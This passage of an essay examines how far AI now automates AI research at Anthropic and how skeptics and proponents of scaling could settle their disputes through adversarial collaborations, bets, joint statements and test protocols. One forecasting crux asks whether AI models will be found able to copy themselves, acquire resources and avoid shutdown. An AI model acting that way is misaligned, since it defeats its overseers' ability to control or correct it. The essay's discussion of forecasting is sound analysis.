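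More training compute may be necessary too. Some better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so researchers could discover them faster than the company could build the data centers needed to use them. Other improvements have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, no matter how capable the agent rewriting it is.

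The evidence about models' judgment is mixed. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing between options at one point in a project is easier than deciding what the project should be, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations.

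### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

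Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

Adoption inside the company was thus extremely fast, but Claude's share of the work does not measure how much faster research became. If Claude took over 26% of researchers' work completely and nothing else changed, then by Amdahl's law, research would become at most 35% faster. The total effect could be larger because Claude also speeds up the work it does not lead, but the index does not measure that total.

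In September, Anthropic found that its pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling. METR's November estimate was higher. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR used the company's benchmark index to calculate that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two findings are compatible because METR had later data and much of its interval lies below two. METR also found that researchers used Claude mainly as an assistant and that little progress yet came from fully autonomous work.

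Most of the evidence on AI-run research comes from the companies that sell the AI:

| Figure | Where it comes from | Self-reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic's ratings of its own records | Yes |
| Engineers contribute 45 times as much code | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | Yes |
| Claude makes work about 4 times faster | A survey of Anthropic's staff | Yes |
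| Claude makes some employees up to 12 times faster | Informal polls on Anthropic's Slack | Yes |
| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times faster | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data | Partly |

Employees can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved since, so the trial doesn't show that AI still slows programmers down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects the fourfold figure and gives a low-confidence guess that Claude's help was equivalent to making employees work about 1.55 times faster.

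### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

In its share filing, Anthropic says that each version of Claude helps build the next and that these gains compound, "continuously accelerating" development. Cunningham and colleagues set out what would have to be true for such an acceleration to sustain itself. AI progress would have to keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

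(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

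To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that engineers got no clear benefit from the earlier model and were four times as productive with the later one. That works out to roughly 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. With Redwood's guess of 1.55 times, each point would have added less than 3%.

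The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues regard their result as tentative and expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

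A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If the gain is 9% and the threshold is 15%, the loop's strength is 9/15, or 0.6. If extra human researchers raise efficiency by 1%, the better AI that results eventually adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. METR's finding that progress roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is therefore consistent with a loop that does not sustain itself.

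Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mostly in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. An AI company could then make extraordinary progress on its training code while its models remained poor at work that is harder to score.

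All these calculations would be more reliable with data that only the companies have. *When AI Builds AI*, published by the Georgetown University policy research center CSET, calls the evidence on automated AI research "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Cunningham and colleagues particularly want to know how much each company spends on running AI models for research.

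### The capability claim each position needs

The positions in this dispute require different claims about what AI will be able to do:

- A proponent of scaling needs claim (c), that today's methods suffice, which slow adoption would not refute.
- *AI 2027* needs AI that can do most AI research, including deciding what to try, and needs that research to produce broad abilities. Its forecast could survive the discovery that language models lack something essential, as long as they could help find it soon enough.
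- *AI as Normal Technology* can accept AI that matches people at most office work. It needs there to be no AI so capable that it can remove the human and institutional limits on adoption.
- A skeptic who thinks AGI is decades away needs today's methods to fall short, and also needs AI built with those methods to be of little help in finding better ones.
- Someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent a rapid takeoff needs no limit on AI's ability as a researcher, only a limit on how much its ideas can achieve without more chips.

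## How to run an exchange that could settle something

Skeptics and proponents of scaling could argue about these claims for years without anyone having to admit a mistake. People have tried to make such arguments more productive with methods such as studies that opponents design together, joint statements, long conversations, bets and maps of each side's reasoning. So far these methods have been better at showing where people disagree than at bringing them closer.

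### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define an adversarial collaboration as one in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. In a laboratory, they can often run the test right away, but people who disagree about the future have to find a question that will be answered soon enough to be useful.

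The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. FRI recruited 11 people who took seriously the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, and 11 who thought it very unlikely. Nine of the 11 risk skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups put the chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 at about 90%. Because they agreed that AI will probably become very capable, the study is better evidence about the method than about scaling.

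The median risk skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and about an hour on each of four questions.

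The risk skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that small drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written. The researchers did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them, and some participants complained of misunderstandings. Still, the study is good evidence that people can restate an opposing view quite well and remain unconvinced.

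To find out how much each candidate crux mattered, the researchers asked for the probability that an event C would happen by 2030 and the probability of catastrophe, U, if it did. They worked out the remaining number from this identity:

P(U) = P(C) · P(U | C) + P(not C) · P(U | not C)

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of C at 20%. If learning that C happened would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, then learning that it did not happen must raise that estimate to 29.7%.

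The identity also shows why it is hard to find a crux for someone who is nearly certain. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability. The forum essayist who put AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000 therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%, or more than a 2% chance to evidence that would raise it to 5%. Proponents who are almost sure of AGI have the same problem in reverse. An exchange is more likely to change minds if the organizers invite people with less extreme estimates.

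One of the best cruxes the two groups shared was whether METR or a similar organization will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median risk skeptic's would not change. Deferring to trusted people is a reasonable way to form beliefs, but it makes a poor crux for a debate because it leaves open what would persuade the researchers.

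Some milestones that people often argue about did not matter. The median participant in either group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030. The groups' forecasts for AI coding were also close, and the risk skeptics gave AI a better chance of solving new mathematics problems than the concerned group did. These results come from quick forecasts by 22 people, so the exact rankings of the questions are uncertain.

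### A joint statement

In July 2025 CSET hosted a workshop that brought together people who wrote *AI 2027* and people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The participants spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's co-authors. The text, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points on which they agree.

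The text defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. All its authors accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have thus named an outcome that would count decisively against their view. When the text came out, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

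The trouble is that both sides expected much the same until about 2029. They agreed that AI might master nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 therefore did little to decide between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why:

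new odds of A over B = old odds × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

If both views give a result the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

A reader commented that the text should say what observation in the next two or three years would change each side's mind most. The authors said they were working on metrics for this. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan had already said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That is a crux with a date, but without a list of tasks or a judge, people can easily disagree about whether today's agents qualify.

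AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the *AI 2027* side's view of the main disagreement. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, making opponents' arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. If this is the main disagreement, the most useful tests for these two groups would measure AI's ability to do AI research.

### A long conversation

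While they both worked at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated AI timelines for about four hours on its podcast. They asked when economic growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. Barnett expected this in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 or more.

Much of the gap came from disagreement over whether AI would soon be able to carry out ordinary plans and adapt them when something went wrong. Erdil doubted it, because big gains in mathematics and coding had not brought similar gains in this kind of competence. He cited a puzzle in which one of 16 numbered files contains a password, and an empty file means that every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Language models opened files at random. Barnett agreed that the failures were real but thought developers might fix them within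 a few years through large-scale reinforcement learning.

They also disagreed about how many obstacles remain. Barnett thought there might be only one or two. Erdil expected more, since solving one problem in AI has often revealed another. He also doubted that developers could keep increasing compute as fast as they had over the previous decade.

Barnett and Erdil's conversation did more to find a crux than most written exchanges, because each could press the other on a specific example. But economic growth was a poor measure for settling their disagreement, because Barnett could be right about what AI can do and still lose if adoption is slow. They also did not agree on a test of planning with a set date. Astra's success at unfamiliar games looks more like what Barnett expected, but Erdil had not agreed beforehand that such games would count.

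### Public bets

A bet forces people to agree on terms and a deadline. Marcus has offered or made several. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe an offer to Elon Musk, who had said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus first offered $100,000, and others raised the stake. AGI would count as achieved if AI met at least three of five conditions.

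Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. His prediction seems to have been wrong, since the leading models of spring 2026 still scored below 1% on games that untrained people could solve. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he challenged this prediction too, and that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either bet, but an unaccepted offer is weak evidence about what the other person believes, since they may dislike the terms or not want to bet.

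The bet with Brundage did go ahead. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%. Even a proponent of scaling who thought AI had an 80% chance of doing eight tasks should have preferred Marcus's side. The bet therefore tests Brundage's very high confidence, which is what he intended, but it reveals little about how skeptical Marcus is.

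A reader of the announcement objected that three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so AI would have to complete at least one of these three. Marcus could win because no AI wrote a great screenplay, even if AI could do everything an ordinary educated adult can.

Forecasts on Metaculus show how much a bet's terms matter. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. A related question asked whether more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed would happen before 2030, apparently referring to the conditions he had offered Musk. Forecasters gave that a 96% chance. So forecasters expected Marcus to win one bet and would have expected him to lose the other, although his general position was the same in both.

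People may also agree on who won but disagree about what the result shows, as Alexander and Marcus did after the image-generator bet. They had not settled in advance what a win would imply.

Carefully written terms can prevent some disputes. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, for example, requires a robot to put away clean dishes without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average time a human takes. It also offers a series of two-year contracts, because people have little incentive to bet on events far in the future. In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll and three others drew up a bet on economic growth with the philosopher Will MacAskill. The terms include a clause on rebounds from recessions, so that a recovery isn't counted as a boom.

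### Mapping the arguments

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies disagreement without asking the opponents to take part. It uses language models to extract arguments about AI's risks and effects from Lex Fridman Podcast episodes released between 2018 and March 2026, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. It then compares optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and marks where their premises conflict. A conflict counts as a "root" if it would remain after the others were resolved.

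One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can keep superintelligent AI under control permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Four of their other disagreements follow from the one about how quickly AI will improve.

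This pattern was common in arguments about existential risk. Causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% and 26%. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, and value judgments were also less common among the roots. This is encouraging because evidence can eventually settle forecasts and many causal claims.

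The map draws on podcast guests, who are not a random sample of experts. The subject was risk, and doubts about a near-term path to superintelligence appeared as only one of the optimists' reasons. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated and the language models had to supply. Two human reviewers fully accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers. A map can show observers which premise to test, but the speakers still have to agree on the test.

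### A protocol for the scaling debate

Many of these exchanges left something open that the participants could have settled beforehand. Before looking at any new evidence, a skeptic and a proponent of scaling should agree on six things:

1. **The claim.** They should say whether they disagree about (a) falling prediction error, (b) rising abilities, (c) whether today's methods suffice for general intelligence, or (d) whether they suffice with resources that someone could supply soon. A failure in 2028 may be strong evidence against (d) but weaker evidence against (c), which has no deadline.
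2. **The definitions.** They need a definition of general intelligence and a list of what counts as "today's methods", so that neither can reclassify an invention afterwards.
3. **The cruxes.** Each person restates the other's argument until the other accepts it, then names a result that would change their own mind. If the cruxes differ, as they mostly did in FRI's study, they need more than one test.
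4. **The predictions.** Each person publishes a probability for every possible result, with a date. They also say how likely the result would be if the other person were right.
5. **The judge.** Each person can choose one judge, and those two can choose a third. One question in FRI's study left the choice of judges to the concerned group, so the answer might have reflected those judges' opinions more than any change in the risk.
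6. **Ambiguous results.** They should decide which scores count as no result, and what happens if the test is contaminated or nobody can run it.

It would also help if each side wrote in advance the paragraph it would publish if it lost. That would make it harder for the loser to accept the result and then deny that it meant anything.

The table applies this to the main cruxes. No skeptic has to accept every row.

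| Crux | Proponents predict | Skeptics predict | Observation that would separate them | How either side could explain it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models handle truly unfamiliar problems? | Systems that mastered ARC-AGI-3 do as well at games in a new format | Scores fall sharply | First scores on secret games, with the same memory features | Proponents: the new interface handicapped the model. Skeptics: developers had trained it on similar games |
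| Is real work becoming reliable? | At 80% success, agents handle real research tasks of over an hour by the end of 2027 | The figure stays below half an hour | An outside audit of tasks drawn at random from company records | Proponents: staff now give agents harder tasks. Skeptics: the tasks were easy to check |
| Can an agent learn a job? | It learns as well as a new employee by the end of 2028 | It stops improving early | A twelve-week trial at real companies | See the full example below |
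| Can models follow rules exactly? | Errors per step keep falling from one generation to the next | Errors level off | Long problems with newly invented rules, and no code allowed | Proponents: in practice the model would write a program. Skeptics: the rules resembled familiar ones |
| Does physical understanding need another design? | Language-based systems keep up with LeCun's type | LeCun's type does much better | Trials of both in unfamiliar homes after training on the same data | Proponents: office work doesn't require it. Skeptics: the language-based system had borrowed LeCun's ideas |
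| Can AI find a missing idea? | An AI proposes a new method that leading companies adopt | AI improves only known methods | Complete research records, which outside experts review | Proponents: people asked it only for small improvements. Skeptics: a person had steered it toward the idea |

### One row in full

Suppose a proponent and a skeptic disagree about whether an agent can learn a job. The numbers here are only an illustration.

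The proponent and the skeptic choose claim (d) and limit it to office work. The proponent says that by the end of 2030, today's methods will produce a system that does most paid office work without supervision. "Today's methods" covers any system built from a pretrained language model, including one with notes, memory modules or updates to its parameters. The skeptic thinks such systems will never learn a job well enough.

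In autumn 2028, ten companies write new procedures for a clerical job, such as handling insurance claims under rules invented for the test. New employees and agents get the same manuals, cases and feedback for twelve weeks. An agent can't cost more than an employee. In the last week, both groups get new kinds of cases, and senior staff grade the work without knowing who did it. The agent passes at a company if it does at least as well as the median new employee.

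Each company also tests a copy of the agent and erases that copy's notes and updates every night. If the erased copy does just as well, the agent had the necessary skill from the start, so the trial doesn't test learning. That company then has to supply a harder job.

Seven or more passes count as a success and three or fewer as a failure. Anything in between counts as no result, as does a government moratorium that prevents the trial.

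If the agent fails, the proponent might blame the harness or say that a better model was about to come out. To prevent this, the proponent chooses the harness, and both sides agree now on whether to repeat the trial in 2029. If the agent succeeds, the skeptic might say that it had seen similar cases in training or that office work doesn't require general intelligence. The invented rules and the erased copy address the first objection, and the skeptic gave up the second by accepting a claim about office work.

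Suppose the proponent gives the claim an 80% chance and the skeptic gives it 10%. They agree that the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, since the agent might learn ten clerical jobs and still fail at most office work. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies each side's odds that the claim is true by 90/30, or 3, and a failure multiplies them by 10/70, or 1/7.

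| | Proponent | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| After a success | 92% | 25% | 67 points |
| After a failure | 36% | 2% | 35 points |

A success would more than double the skeptic's estimate but hardly narrow the gap, because the proponent would become more confident too. A failure would halve the gap. If they want a success to be more persuasive, they need a harder test that an agent would be unlikely to pass if the claim were false.

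### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin gave a reason to doubt that any such protocol will work. In "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985), he argued that people can settle a question by argument only if they share many beliefs and ways of resolving disputes. Without this common ground, their disagreement is deep and may persist even if everyone is well informed and fair-minded. If skeptics and proponents disagree in this way about what counts as evidence, they will also disagree about what a test shows.

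FRI's study gives this objection some support. The risk skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and often started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has driven others extinct. Weeks of discussion did not remove these differences. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

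People can agree on a protocol without sharing a view of the world. Marcus and Alexander can disagree about what strange errors reveal about a mind and still agree on how to score a trial. They only need a result to which they give different probabilities and a rule for deciding whether it happened. FRI's participants agreed on questions of this kind despite their different starting points.

Their disagreement may also have been shallower than it looked. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the risk skeptics. The groups differed much more about speed. The median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the risk skeptics. Evidence about the pace of AI progress can bear on the disagreement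 about speed, though it may take decades to accumulate.

Fogelin could still be right about some people. If a skeptic or a proponent can't name any result that would lower their confidence, the protocol stops at the third step. Observers then at least know that further test results are unlikely to change that person's mind.

For everyone else, one test will rarely be enough. In the example, three independent successes of the same strength would raise the skeptic's estimate from 10% to 75%, and three failures would lower the proponent's from 80% to about 1%. Real tests would not be fully independent, because the same few models would take all of them and might share strengths or benefit from the same kind of preparation. So the two sides would need more than three tests, or tests that are very different from one another.
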